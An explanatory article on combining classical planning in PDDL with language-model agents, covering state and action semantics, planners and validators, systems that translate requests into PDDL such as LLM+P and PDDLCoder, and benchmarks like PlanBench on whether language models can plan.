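# Combining classical planning with language-model agents

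## The basic ideas of classical planning and language-model agents

Classical planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, when every action's effects are known in advance. Programs called planners solve such problems by search. They need a formal description of the task, which researchers usually write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

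A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that works in a loop. It takes an action through a software tool, reads the result and then takes the next action. It doesn't need a formal description of the task, but its steps aren't guaranteed to reach the goal. Since 2023, researchers have combined classical planning with these agents, so that a planner, or a structure borrowed from planning, determines part of what the model would otherwise decide.

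### States, actions and goals

A planner works on a set of facts. A predicate is a statement that can be true or false of the objects in a task, such as "package x is at place y". Replacing x and y with specific objects gives a fact. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Any fact not in the set counts as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption.

A goal is also a set of facts. A state satisfies the goal if it contains all of them, whatever else it contains. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, give the example of a robot that must bring a cake from the backyard into the kitchen, where there is a dog. The goal specifies only the cake's location, so the dog may be anywhere.

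An action has a precondition, which lists what must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which list what it makes true and what it makes false. Write pre(a) for the precondition of action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. The whole of state change then fits in one rule:

- Action a can be taken in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, if s contains every fact in pre(a).
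- The new state is s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a): take s, strike out the facts in del(a), then put in those in add(a).

Every fact the action does not mention stays the same. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action can be taken in the state the previous one produced, and the last action produces a state that contains the goal.

### A delivery with two packages

Take a truck, a red package and a blue package, all at a depot. Both packages should end up at a shop, and a road joins the two places. Three actions are enough:

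| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| load(package, place) | truck-at(place), at(package, place) | loaded(package) | at(package, place) |
| drive(from, to) | truck-at(from), road(from, to) | truck-at(to) | truck-at(from) |
| unload(package, place) | truck-at(place), loaded(package) | at(package, place) | loaded(package) |

In PDDL the second of these looks like this, with question marks in front of the parameters and "not" in front of a fact that the action makes false:

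```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (truck-at ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (truck-at ?to) (not (truck-at ?from))))
```

A PDDL task normally comes in two files. One contains the domain model, which defines the predicates and actions, and the other contains a single problem's objects, starting state and goal. The same domain model works for two packages or two hundred, and only the problem file changes. The language's first manual, *PDDL*, written for a planning competition in 1998, describes it as a way to express the "physics" of a domain.

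Five actions solve the delivery. The table leaves out the road, since no action changes it.

| Step | Action | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | truck-at(depot), at(red, depot), at(blue, depot) |
| 1 | load(red, depot) | truck-at(depot), loaded(red), at(blue, depot) |
| 2 | load(blue, depot) | truck-at(depot), loaded(red), loaded(blue) |
| 3 | drive(depot, shop) | truck-at(shop), loaded(red), loaded(blue) |
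| 4 | unload(red, shop) | truck-at(shop), at(red, shop), loaded(blue) |
| 5 | unload(blue, shop) | truck-at(shop), at(red, shop), at(blue, shop) |

The sequence is stricter than the task requires, because the blue package could just as well go in first. A plan graph shows how much of the order matters. It is a directed graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges say which step must come before which:

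```
load red  ---+               +--->  unload red
             |               |
             +--->  drive ---+
             |               |
load blue ---+               +--->  unload blue
```

*Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that goes back to the 1990s to decide where an arrow belongs. An earlier action must stay before a later one if it makes true something that the later one needs, if it makes true something that the later one makes false, or if it needs something that the later one makes false. Driving must come before unloading because it makes truck-at(shop) true, which unloading needs. Loading must come before driving because it needs truck-at(depot), which driving makes false. None of the three conditions holds between the two loads or between the two unloads, so each pair can go in either order and the graph stands for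 four sequences.

Bäckström (2011), in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans*, counts such a plan as valid only if every sequence that respects the arrows is valid. Two steps without an arrow between them can go in either order, but they can't necessarily happen at the same time. For example, a depot with one worker has the same graph as a depot with two. Removing arrows also doesn't always produce the fastest plan. In Bäckström's example of a toy-car factory, nine steps take 29 time units when done one after another, and removing the unnecessary arrows cuts this to 25. Mounting the top before the wheels, the reverse of the original order, saves considerably more time. Removing arrows can't produce that order, because both steps work on the same chassis, so one must come first and the arrow between them has to stay.

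The number of unnecessary ordering constraints in a plan depends on the task. Togarepi and colleagues removed them from 71 plans that a planner had built by breaking large tasks into smaller ones. The number of constraints fell by about a tenth on average, and in one group of problems it did not fall at all.

### How a planner searches

The delivery has 18 reachable states, because the truck is in one of two places and each of the two packages is at the depot, in the truck or at the shop. With ten packages and five places, there are about 300 million. Deciding whether a plan exists is a PSPACE-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

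Planners search only a small part of the space. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes Fast Downward, a planner that begins at the starting state and applies every action whose precondition holds there, which produces a set of neighbouring states. It picks one of these and repeats the process until it reaches a state that contains the goal. It chooses the next state with a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. The simplest policy always takes the state with the lowest estimate.

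A crude heuristic for deliveries would count the loads and unloads still to do, which is four at the start. Loading the red package reduces the count to three, while driving off empty leaves it at four, so the search loads first. LAMA, a planner built on Fast Downward, adds a cleverer estimate. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) explains that it works out in advance which facts must become true at some point in every plan (here, that the red package is in the truck and that the truck is at the shop) and counts how many are still missing. After finding a first plan, LAMA restarts the search from the beginning to look for a better one, and continues until time runs out or there is nothing left to search.

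A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists. The search is sound because it takes only actions whose preconditions hold and returns a plan only when it reaches the goal. A bad heuristic therefore wastes time but doesn't produce invalid plans, and *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) relies on this. LAMA's first search reports failure only when it has no states left to try, so a reported failure means that no plan exists. Completeness doesn't limit how long a search takes, however. At the 2008 planning competition, each planner had 30 minutes per task, and a planner that ran out of time had not shown whether a plan existed.

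A language model that writes out a plan provides neither guarantee, even if its plans are often correct. The usual remedy for lacking the first is a validator, a program that checks whether a plan reaches the goal under a given domain model. The standard validator is VAL, which Howey and Long (2003) presented in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* after a planning competition had settled what the language's constructs mean. VAL simulates the plan, checking each action's precondition in turn, and then compares the final state with the goal. If a plan for the delivery left out the second load, VAL would reject it at the step that unloads the blue package, because loaded(blue) would be false.

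Checking a plan is much simpler than finding one, so a validator can be a small program that people can inspect more easily than a planner. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) see this as the value of a validator in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*. They add that the validator VAL has grown complicated as PDDL has added durations and continuous change. They built a validator for plans with durations and gave a machine-checked proof that it is correct.

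### What the promise leaves out

Soundness and completeness are guaranteed only relative to the domain model. If the model misdescribes the world, a valid plan can fail, and checking it against the same model won't reveal the problem. For example, suppose the person who wrote the delivery actions forgot to require that the truck be at the place where it unloads. Loading both packages and then unloading them "at the shop" without driving anywhere is then a valid plan, and shorter than the real solution. A sound planner may return this plan, and VAL will accept it.

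*Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020) separates checking a plan against a domain model from checking whether the domain model captures what experts know about the world, which takes testing. The second check matters more when a language model writes the PDDL. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) find that most such systems use VAL to catch syntax errors and seldom deal with deeper ones, such as missing preconditions or unintended side effects.

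Some mismatches go deeper than a mistake in one action, because classical planning makes three assumptions about every task:

- The starting state contains all the relevant facts, and the planner can rely on them.
- Each action has exactly the effects in its description, every time.
- The set of objects is finite and fixed before planning begins.

The closed-world assumption makes the first of these assumptions stricter than it looks, because a fact cannot be marked as unknown. A file that nobody has looked for and a file that does not exist are both absent from the state. Katz and colleagues illustrate the problem with AppWorld, a test environment in which agents operate everyday apps through programming interfaces. Whether an agent can make a particular payment may depend on information it can get only by querying the app. An instruction to pay "all" friends violates the third assumption,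 because the number of friends is unknown when planning starts.

Under partial observability, an agent cannot see all the facts its plan depends on. Planning researchers have developed extended formalisms for this case and for actions with uncertain effects, but finding a plan with them takes more computation. A common compromise, called replanning, is to plan as if the classical assumptions held, observe what happens, and make a new plan when the results differ from what the planning model predicted.

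### Language-model agents

An ordinary agent has no domain model. The software around the language model, called the harness or scaffolding, sends it the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model outputs some reasoning, chooses the next step and writes a command for it, such as a line for the computer's shell, a search query or a call to a booking service. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends the updated record back with the request and tool descriptions. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

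Given the delivery, such an agent would issue a load command, read that the red package is aboard, and continue from there. Its plan, if it made one, exists only as text in a growing record, which leads to the loop's well-known failures. The agent can lose track of the plan, drive off with one package and report success. It can repeat a step, because it has to work out from the record that the red package is already loaded. It can also choose the right step but write the command with a wrong option or a misplaced quotation mark, so that the tool returns an error. A classical planner avoids the first two failures as long as its model is correct, because it keeps the state explicitly, the precondition of loading fails for a package that is already in the truck, and the search does not end before the goal holds.

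The agent's method also takes more resources to run. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that classical planning often ignores the computation used by search, whereas an agent's deliberation directly adds to the text it processes, the time it takes and the tool calls it makes. An agent's planning therefore includes deciding how long to deliberate.

A language-model agent, however, can use information that nobody put into a model. It can read a note on the shop's door and leave a parcel next door as instructed, whereas the planner has no predicate for notes. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026), in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, try to keep some of the advantages of both in a travel-booking system. A PDDL planner produces a plan to book a flight and then a hotel. For each booking, a language-model agent looks through the real offers and picks one that suits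 the budget, which the planner's model leaves out. The agent may choose a flight that makes a later part of the plan unworkable, so the system checks the outcome of every booking and replans when it finds a conflict.

Designs like this one differ mainly in how they divide three jobs: writing the domain model, choosing the next step, and writing the command that runs. A human expert or a language model may write the domain model, or there may be none, as in an ordinary agent. Any guarantee the planner gives is only as reliable as that model. A planner chooses the next step in LLM+P, which uses a language model to translate a request into PDDL, and in CheckMate, where it directs a penetration-testing agent. In other designs, the language model chooses within limits set by a graph or a checking program. The language model may write a new command each time, or a developer may have written it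 in advance as a predefined action, with only the parameters left to fill in.

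## Translating requests into formal planning problems

Most people can describe a planning problem in words, but few can write PDDL. Researchers therefore tried having a language model translate the request into PDDL, which a classical planner then uses to find the steps. In LLM+P, which established this approach in 2023, a person still wrote the domain model and the language model wrote only the problem file. In later systems, the language model wrote the domain model as well. This saves an expert's time, but it means nobody who knows the task has checked the rules the planner relies on.

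### LLM+P

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2023) combined the language model GPT-4 with the planner Fast Downward. In one test, the system ran on a home robot with a single gripper. The user asked it to put away a bottle of mustard, which stood on the coffee table but belonged in the pantry, and to get rid of an empty soup can on the side table.

GPT-4 first translated the request, along with a description of the home, into a problem file. Much of this work goes fact by fact:

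| In the request | In the problem file |
|---|---|
| The robot is at the coffee table | `(robot-at coffee-table)` |
| So is the bottle | `(at mustard-bottle coffee-table)` |
| The can is on the side table | `(at soup-can side-table)` |
| The two tables are 10 units apart | `(= (distance coffee-table side-table) 10)` |
| The bottle belongs in the pantry | `(at mustard-bottle pantry)`, as part of the goal |
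| The can belongs in the bin | `(at soup-can recycle-bin)`, as part of the goal |

Fast Downward then read this file and a domain file describing the robot's actions, and searched for the lowest-cost plan. It found one with eight steps. The robot picks up the bottle, carries it to the room with the side table and the bin, and puts it down. It grasps the can, drops it in the bin, picks up the bottle again, drives to the kitchen and places the bottle in the pantry. Finally, GPT-4 put the plan back into ordinary sentences. A robot can also pass the actions directly to its own routines for moving and grasping.

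The plan had a total cost of 22. When GPT-4 planned the same task by itself, its plan had the robot take the bottle to the pantry first and then go back for the can, at a cost of 31. Both plans work, but only the planner compared the costs of alternatives.

Liu and colleagues also tested the system on seven domains from past planning competitions, with 20 tasks in each and a limit of 200 seconds per search. The table shows how often each method produced a plan that reached the goal, whether or not the plan was optimal.

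| Domain | Task | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | mix cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | rearrange stacks of blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile | paint patterns on a floor | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers | carry objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storage | move crates with hoists | 25% | 85% |
| Termes | build towers that the robot climbs | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld | change flat tyres | 15% | 90% |

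The average rises from 17% to 69%. GPT-4 alone failed mainly because it ignored preconditions. For example, it reused shot glasses without cleaning them and told a robot to paint a tile that was not next to it. LLM+P's failures mostly came from the translation. In Floortile, GPT-4 left out which tiles are neighbours, so the planner could not move the robots and found no plan.

The table's figures for LLM+P depend on a worked example in the prompt, which gives a sample problem in words followed by its correct PDDL file. Without the example, LLM+P solved no problems in any of the seven domains. In one failed file, GPT-4 used a predicate called `empty` where the domain file had `arm-empty`, and it left out the fact that the bottom block stood on the table. The prompt had not listed the domain's predicates, so without the example to show their names, GPT-4 had to guess them.

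People did much of the work. For each domain, an expert wrote the domain file, including every precondition and effect, and someone supplied the example. GPT-4 chose the objects, facts and goals to include, and the planner chose the steps. GPT-4 could not change the steps afterwards, so the robot would throw away the soup can even if it turned out to be half full.

Translation of requests into formal planning problems has improved a great deal since 2023. *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models* (Saraiva and Kirste, 2026) tested two open-weight models on 2,550 problems from three standard domains, giving them a description of the domain but no worked example. When the models wrote the whole file at once, 7.1% and 5.5% of the files differed from the reference file in some fact or goal. When the models instead built each problem through tool calls, typically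 adding a few objects, facts or goals at a time, the errors fell to 6 and 15 problems (0.2% and 0.6%). A planning library stored the problem as it grew and rejected any addition that did not fit the domain, such as a fact about an undeclared object. However, the requests came from templates with fixed wording, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method handles requests as people normally phrase them.

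### When the language model also writes the domain model

A domain model is harder to write than a problem file. The language model has no list of predicates to follow, and one wrong precondition affects every problem in the domain.

Guan and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the domain model one action at a time. As Katz and colleagues describe the method, the language model starts with a detailed description of the task, some examples and an empty list of predicates. For each action, it proposes parameters, preconditions and effects. It adds any new predicate it needs to the list, with an explanation in words, so that later actions can use it. It then revises its draft in response to errors from a validator and corrections from a person. The system built by Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025) works without human corrections. It generates several versions of each action to cover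 different readings of the description, then filters and ranks them with a program that measures similarity of meaning.

NL2Plan (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024) writes both PDDL files from a short text. It follows a fixed sequence of steps, similar to the order in which students learn to write PDDL, and makes one round of repairs at the end. The fixed sequence is a drawback when an early step goes wrong. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) reports that NL2Plan produced files with invalid syntax for 34 of 106 problems. Some of these files contained an invalid action name, which NL2Plan could not change once it had written it.

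*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu et al., December 2025) uses a language model, the orchestrator, to choose the repairs. The orchestrator first turns the request into a structured summary of the objects, goals and constraints, and then into a draft of both PDDL files. A planner tries to solve the draft and a validator checks the result. The orchestrator reads the logs and picks one of several specialised agents, each a language model with a prompt for one kind of fault. For example, one agent repairs syntax and another looks for constraints in the request that are missing from the PDDL. If no agent suits the fault, the orchestrator can have a new prompt written for it. The planner then tries again, for up to four rounds.

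How much the system helped depended on the model. On four task sets from PlanBench, a benchmark for planning with language models, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 28% of tasks alone and 97.5% with the system. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 98% either way. On a set of scheduling tasks, such as finding a time when several people can meet, the system did not clearly improve either model's results. La Malfa and colleagues point out that these tasks require satisfying a list of constraints and involve little sequencing of actions.

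In one case, translation reduced performance. On the hardest versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% when it wrote the plan directly and 20% when it had to translate the puzzle into PDDL.

These scores are somewhat noisy because another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each plan matched the reference answer. When La Malfa and colleagues had it judge the same results three times, the success rate on a task varied by up to 12 percentage points. GPT-5.4's gain on PlanBench is far larger than that, but the differences on the scheduling tasks are not.

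### Training the orchestrator

The orchestrator in this design is a large commercial model, and every round requires a paid call to it. HALO replaces it with a much smaller model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that runs on a single consumer graphics card (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026, *Training the Orchestrator*).

To get training data, they ran GPT-5-mini as the orchestrator on problems from 11 domains. They kept only the runs that ended in a plan the validator accepted, and multiplied these by rewording the requests and renaming the objects. After another filter, they took each choice of agent in the remaining runs as an example of a good choice, which gave 12,000 to 15,000 examples. From these the small model learned to read the current files and error messages and output a single number, which stands for one of 21 agents. Three choices never reach the model,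 because fixed rules make them:

- If there is no domain file yet, call the agent that writes one from scratch.
- If there is a syntax error, call the syntax agent.
- If the validator accepts the plan, stop.

On PlanBench, HALO solved 94.9% of problems, compared with 91.6% when GPT-5-mini was the orchestrator and 97.8% when Gemini 3 Flash was. Choosing the agents cost about $0.004 per problem with HALO, $0.18 with GPT-5-mini and $0.06 with Gemini. The repairs cost extra because most of the agents are calls to a language model, but HALO needed fewer calls in total, 2.2 per problem compared with 4.8 for GPT-5-mini.

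HALO's largest gain was on the scheduling tasks, where it scored 88.8% against 51.5% for GPT-5-mini, but this result is harder to interpret. Mangannavar and colleagues count a plan as successful if the validator accepts it under the PDDL that the system itself wrote. Their baseline scores for PlanBench and the scheduling tasks are the same, to one decimal place, as the averages in La Malfa and colleagues' study, where a plan had to match a reference answer. If the baselines come from that study, HALO was scored by a more lenient standard than the systems it was compared with.

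HALO's third rule has a similar weakness. It ends the repairs as soon as the validator accepts a plan, even if the domain model is wrong.

### How a missing precondition gets through

Laule and colleagues created a test domain in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings on pegs. A simplified version shows how a missing precondition, like the one in the delivery example, gets past each automatic check in turn. There are three pegs: left, middle and right. A red ring is on the left peg with a blue ring on top of it, and the goal is to have the red ring on the right peg. The arm picks up a ring with this action:

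```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?ring ?below)
  :precondition (and (on ?ring ?below)
                     (clear ?ring)
                     (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?ring) (clear ?below)
               (not (on ?ring ?below))
               (not (clear ?ring))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

Here `clear` means that nothing lies on top. A second action, place, puts the ring that the arm is holding onto a clear peg or a clear ring. With these rules the shortest plan has four steps:

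1. pick(blue, red)
2. place(blue, middle)
3. pick(red, left)
4. place(red, right)

Now delete the line `(clear ?ring)` from the precondition of pick.

The file still parses because everything a syntax check covers, such as brackets, predicate names and the number of parameters, is valid.

The planner returns a plan, and a shorter one: pick(red, left), then place(red, right).

The validator accepts the plan. The first step requires the red ring to be on the left peg and the hand to be empty, and both are true. The second requires the arm to be holding the red ring and the right peg to be clear, and both are true after the first step. The final state contains the goal.

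The plan fails on a real robot. The gripper picks up the blue ring, because it is on top, and moves it to the right peg, leaving the red ring where it started.

The faulty model's final state contradicts itself, since the blue ring is on the red ring and the red ring is clear. Neither the planner nor the validator detects this, because PDDL has no rule connecting the two facts. Katz and colleagues suggest that systems could use invariants, statements that hold in every state the actions can produce, as feedback on generated models. "A ring with another ring on it is never clear" is an invariant of the correct model, and a program that checked it would catch this mistake.

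Deleting a precondition keeps every valid plan valid and makes some new plans possible, so it causes no failure that would trigger a repair loop. Mistakes that make the rules too strict, such as an extra precondition, often leave the problem with no solution. The planner then reports the failure, as it did with the disconnected tiles in Floortile, and the loop can start a repair. A loop that accepts any solvable file can even introduce the ring mistake, since loosening a precondition is one way to make an unsolvable problem solvable. Planners also favour short plans, so they are likely to use a shortcut that the missing precondition should have forbidden.

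### Checking the plan against the request

PDDLCoder, a system Laule and colleagues presented in August 2026, tries to catch this kind of mistake by having a language model read the finished plan. It works much like a coding agent. The model receives a description of the domain and problem, along with the names of the actions and their essential parameters, and has to work out the predicates, preconditions and effects itself. It can create, read and edit PDDL files, check their syntax and run a planner, in any order, for up to 50 rounds.

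Another tool puts the plan in a second prompt, along with the original request but not the PDDL. Laule and colleagues left out the PDDL so that the model would judge whether the steps make physical sense and not focus on the details of the file. For the two-step ring plan, the model can point out that the red ring lies under the blue one. The main agent then corrects the domain model and runs the planner again.

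Laule and colleagues tested the system by executing each plan in a simulator with its own correct rules, which the system never saw. They used 106 problems from four domains, and the same model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, for every method:

| Method | What finds the steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | planner | 89.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning in one prompt | language model | 74.5% |
| ISR-LLM, which checks and revises its own plans | language model | 69.8% |
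| NL2Plan | planner | 45.3% |
| VML_PDDL, which picks the best of several drafts | planner | 34.9% |

The two older systems with a planner did worse than a language model without one because their PDDL was faulty. About half of the VML_PDDL files failed the syntax check.

Laule and colleagues then tested PDDLCoder with parts removed. Without the tool that reads the plan, the success rate fell from 89.6% to 68.9% overall and from 93% to 40% on the ring problems. In 28 of the 33 failures, the planner found a plan but the simulator rejected it, as happens when a precondition is missing. On the Tower of Hanoi, the system solved 17 of 20 problems without the tool and 15 with it, though each configuration ran only once.

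A version of PDDLCoder that used the same tools in a fixed order had a success rate of 56.6%. The two versions did not have the same budget, and a better fixed order may exist, but the gap suggests that the freedom to choose the next repair mattered a good deal. The benefit of this freedom depends on having a capable model. With Gemma 4, a smaller open-weight model, PDDLCoder solved 61% of the problems, and with Llama 4 Scout it solved none, mostly because that model could not write valid PDDL.

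PDDLCoder also reads far more text than the single prompt, averaging 173,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem against about 2,500. In return, the user gets a domain model that a planner can reuse without the language model. The single prompt failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test.

### How researchers test a generated model

The simulator determined whether each plan worked, but a simulator exists only where someone has already written the correct rules. The other reliable tests also require correct rules written in advance, because they compare the generated PDDL with a reference version.

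The simplest way to check a generated problem file is to compare it with a correct one. A program looks for a way to match the objects in the two files, so that differences in names don't count, and then checks whether the facts and goals agree. A file can parse and still be wrong. Saraiva and Kirste cite a study by Zuo and colleagues in which 96.1% of GPT-4o's problem files parsed but only 24.8% were correct.

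Comparing files works less well for domain models, because two correct models can look quite different. One author may write `clear` for a ring with nothing on it, and another `covered` for the opposite. Katz and colleagues report that Oswald and others (2024) therefore compared the plans that two models allow rather than how similar their actions looked.

In the ring example, a validator can check some plans that are valid under the generated model against the reference model, and some plans that are valid under the reference against the generated model. The two-step plan fails under the reference, so the generated model is too loose. If a plan from the reference had failed under the generated model, the generated model would be too strict. A model with `covered` in place of `clear` would correctly pass in both directions. The comparison can only cover a sample, since an arm that can pick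 up a ring and put it back any number of times has infinitely many valid plans.

Outside a benchmark, a system has no reference PDDL to compare its output against, so it must judge for itself whether the output is good enough. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, measured how well a system can do this. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a correct domain file and asked for the problem file, with up to two rounds of repairs. The system accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the domain, and had a plan that VAL accepted, and if a language model judged that it matched the request.

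On one benchmark, the system accepted 58% of the files when the prompt included a worked example, but only 42% matched the reference. On problems with durations and numerical quantities, it accepted 73% and only 7% matched. The comparison is strict, so some of the files that didn't match may still be correct. Rosa and colleagues treat the match rate as a measure of how often the model reproduces the reference. They found the same pattern with the newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

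The repairs sometimes made the results worse. On a group of three domains, without a worked example in the prompt, the share of accepted files rose slightly, from 40% to 42%, while the share that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%. Katz and colleagues criticise repair loops in general for this kind of risk, because the loops accept each new suggestion from the language model without checking whether it improves on the previous version.

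The weakest part of the acceptance test was the language model that read the files. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 13. It had accepted 3 files that misrepresented the request and rejected 8 that were faithful. PDDLCoder's reader looks at a plan instead of PDDL, and the ring results suggest that it does its job better. Neither reader can guarantee that a domain model is right.

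### Planners and learned policies in robots

Language models that plan in text are one alternative to the translation systems. In robotics, another is the vision-language-action model. This neural network takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements, without a domain model or a separate plan.

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang et al., 2026) compared a planner-based system with two vision-language-action models on a task in which a robot moves blocks under explicit procedural rules. In the planner-based system, a PDDL planner chose the steps and learned controllers carried out the movements. It succeeded in 95% of attempts, while the better vision-language-action model, a version of the openly available π0 fine-tuned for the task, succeeded in 34%. On a four-block version that was not included in training, the planner-based system succeeded in 78% of attempts,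 and both vision-language-action models failed every attempt. Training these models took nearly 100 times as much energy as training the planner-based system.

The task favours a planner, since its rules are explicit and easy to write as preconditions. The 34% also reflects one training method, and others have since done much better on other tasks. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) describes a method that continues the training by trial and error. It raised a model's average success rate on six simulated tasks from 31.9% to 90.0%, and reached 97.6% on a standard set of long tasks. These results don't show whether such a model would learn to follow the rules of the block task, or how much energy that would take.

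A robot that plans with PDDL also needs its starting state written down. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) presents a system in which a model that can process images explores the surroundings and builds the starting state from what it sees. The same model then proposes steps, and the software lets it choose only actions whose preconditions hold. In this system, models with 4 to 27 billion parameters clearly outperformed larger ones that went directly from images to actions, and they needed fewer images.

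## Letting the language model plan and a program check the result

In LLM+P and its successors, a language model describes the task and a planner chooses the steps. In other systems, the language model writes the plan and a program such as VAL checks it against the domain model. Someone still has to write the domain model, but these systems don't need a search program.

Such a system finds a plan only if the model can write a valid one within a reasonable number of attempts. In 2023, about 12% of the best model's plans were valid, and some researchers concluded that language models can't plan. By 2026, one language model was solving more competition tasks than the best planners.

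### The case that language models cannot plan

That conclusion came from a group at Arizona State University that includes Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati. They distrusted earlier claims because researchers had often asked models for everyday plans, such as one for a wedding, and accepted whatever looked plausible. A wedding plan can be missing a step without anyone noticing, because nobody follows it literally.

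*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) takes its problems from planning competition domains so that a program can mark the answers. Each prompt explains in English which actions exist and when each is allowed, shows a solved problem and then gives a new one. Software converts the model's answer into formal actions, and a validator checks them. The benchmark has eight kinds of test, including writing a plan, finding the lowest-cost plan, explaining why a given plan fails, and replanning after an unexpected change.

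In one problem, a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block stands on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 gave this plan:

1. Unstack the yellow block from the orange one.
2. Put down the yellow block.
3. Unstack the red block from the blue one.
4. Put down the red block.
5. Pick up the orange block.
6. Stack the orange block on the red one.

The plan is valid and counts as a success. Steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary because the red block already had nothing on it, so the reference plan has only four steps.

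In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and it solved about 35%. Of 50 people given one problem each from the same set, 39 (78%) solved theirs. On Logistics, which involves moving packages by truck and plane, GPT-4 solved at most 14%. GPT-3 solved only 20% of Blocksworld problems even after further training on 1,000 solved examples.

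Another test kept the problems the same and changed only the names. Picking up a block became "attack", being on the table became "planet", and having an empty hand became "harmony", so an attack required planet and harmony. Renaming doesn't affect a planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels. Drew McDermott had introduced such disguised domains into the planning competition in 1998 to check that the planners didn't depend on knowledge of particular domains.

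GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems with the original names, one with the misleading names, and none when random strings replaced the names. Even with a solved example in the prompt, it solved only 26 of the problems with misleading names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the model was matching patterns, since reasoning about the rules would work with any names.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general argument in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. A language model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question is, so they think it can't do principled reasoning by itself. They think it instead retrieves something similar from its training data, which would explain why unfamiliar names hurt its performance so much. They also distinguish knowing which actions exist and what they do from assembling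 those actions into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. Language models can supply a lot of knowledge about actions, and Kambhampati and colleagues think people mistake this for the ability to assemble a plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that a model that can't write a good plan can still recognise a bad one. Checking is usually easier than searching, but they argue that the difficulty of a problem should make no difference to a system that only retrieves. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised its own colourings and tried again, the results got worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

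The argument about time applies best to models that answer immediately. Later models write out their reasoning first, and can reason for longer on harder questions. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same group, accepted this difference, describing earlier models as approximate retrievers and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as an approximate reasoner. It also argued that a cheaper model with a checker could sometimes match o1 for much less money, and with a guarantee of correctness that o1 lacks.

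Others disputed the conclusion even for the older models. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) wrote prompts with examples of a whole search, including wrong turns, and had the model restate the current state from time to time to keep track of it. They report that this method beat both the human score on Blocksworld and systems with an external checker. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) also reports strong results from models that criticise their own plans.

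### Sending the errors back to the model

Kambhampati and colleagues do see a use for language models in planning. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes plans and a set of critics checks them. The system works in a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Each critic checks one aspect of it. VAL can check the preconditions and the goal, while another program checks the budget or the timetable.
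3. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, which may contain only the news that the plan failed, one error, or all of them.
4. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until every critic of correctness accepts one or the system reaches its limit.

A language model can serve as a critic for matters of style, such as whether a plan will make sense to the people who see it. The critics that check correctness must be sound, because the guarantee that a plan is correct comes from them.

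People help write the domain model and clarify the request, but they take no part in the loop of planning and checking. This saves their time and keeps the test valid, since a person who repeatedly points out errors may end up doing the planning. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

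Valmeekam and colleagues tried the loop with GPT-4 and VAL on problems that GPT-4 had failed at first, 50 from each domain. Within 15 rounds, it solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the Logistics problems. Successful cases took between three and four rounds on average. On Blocksworld with misleading names, it solved 10% of the problems.

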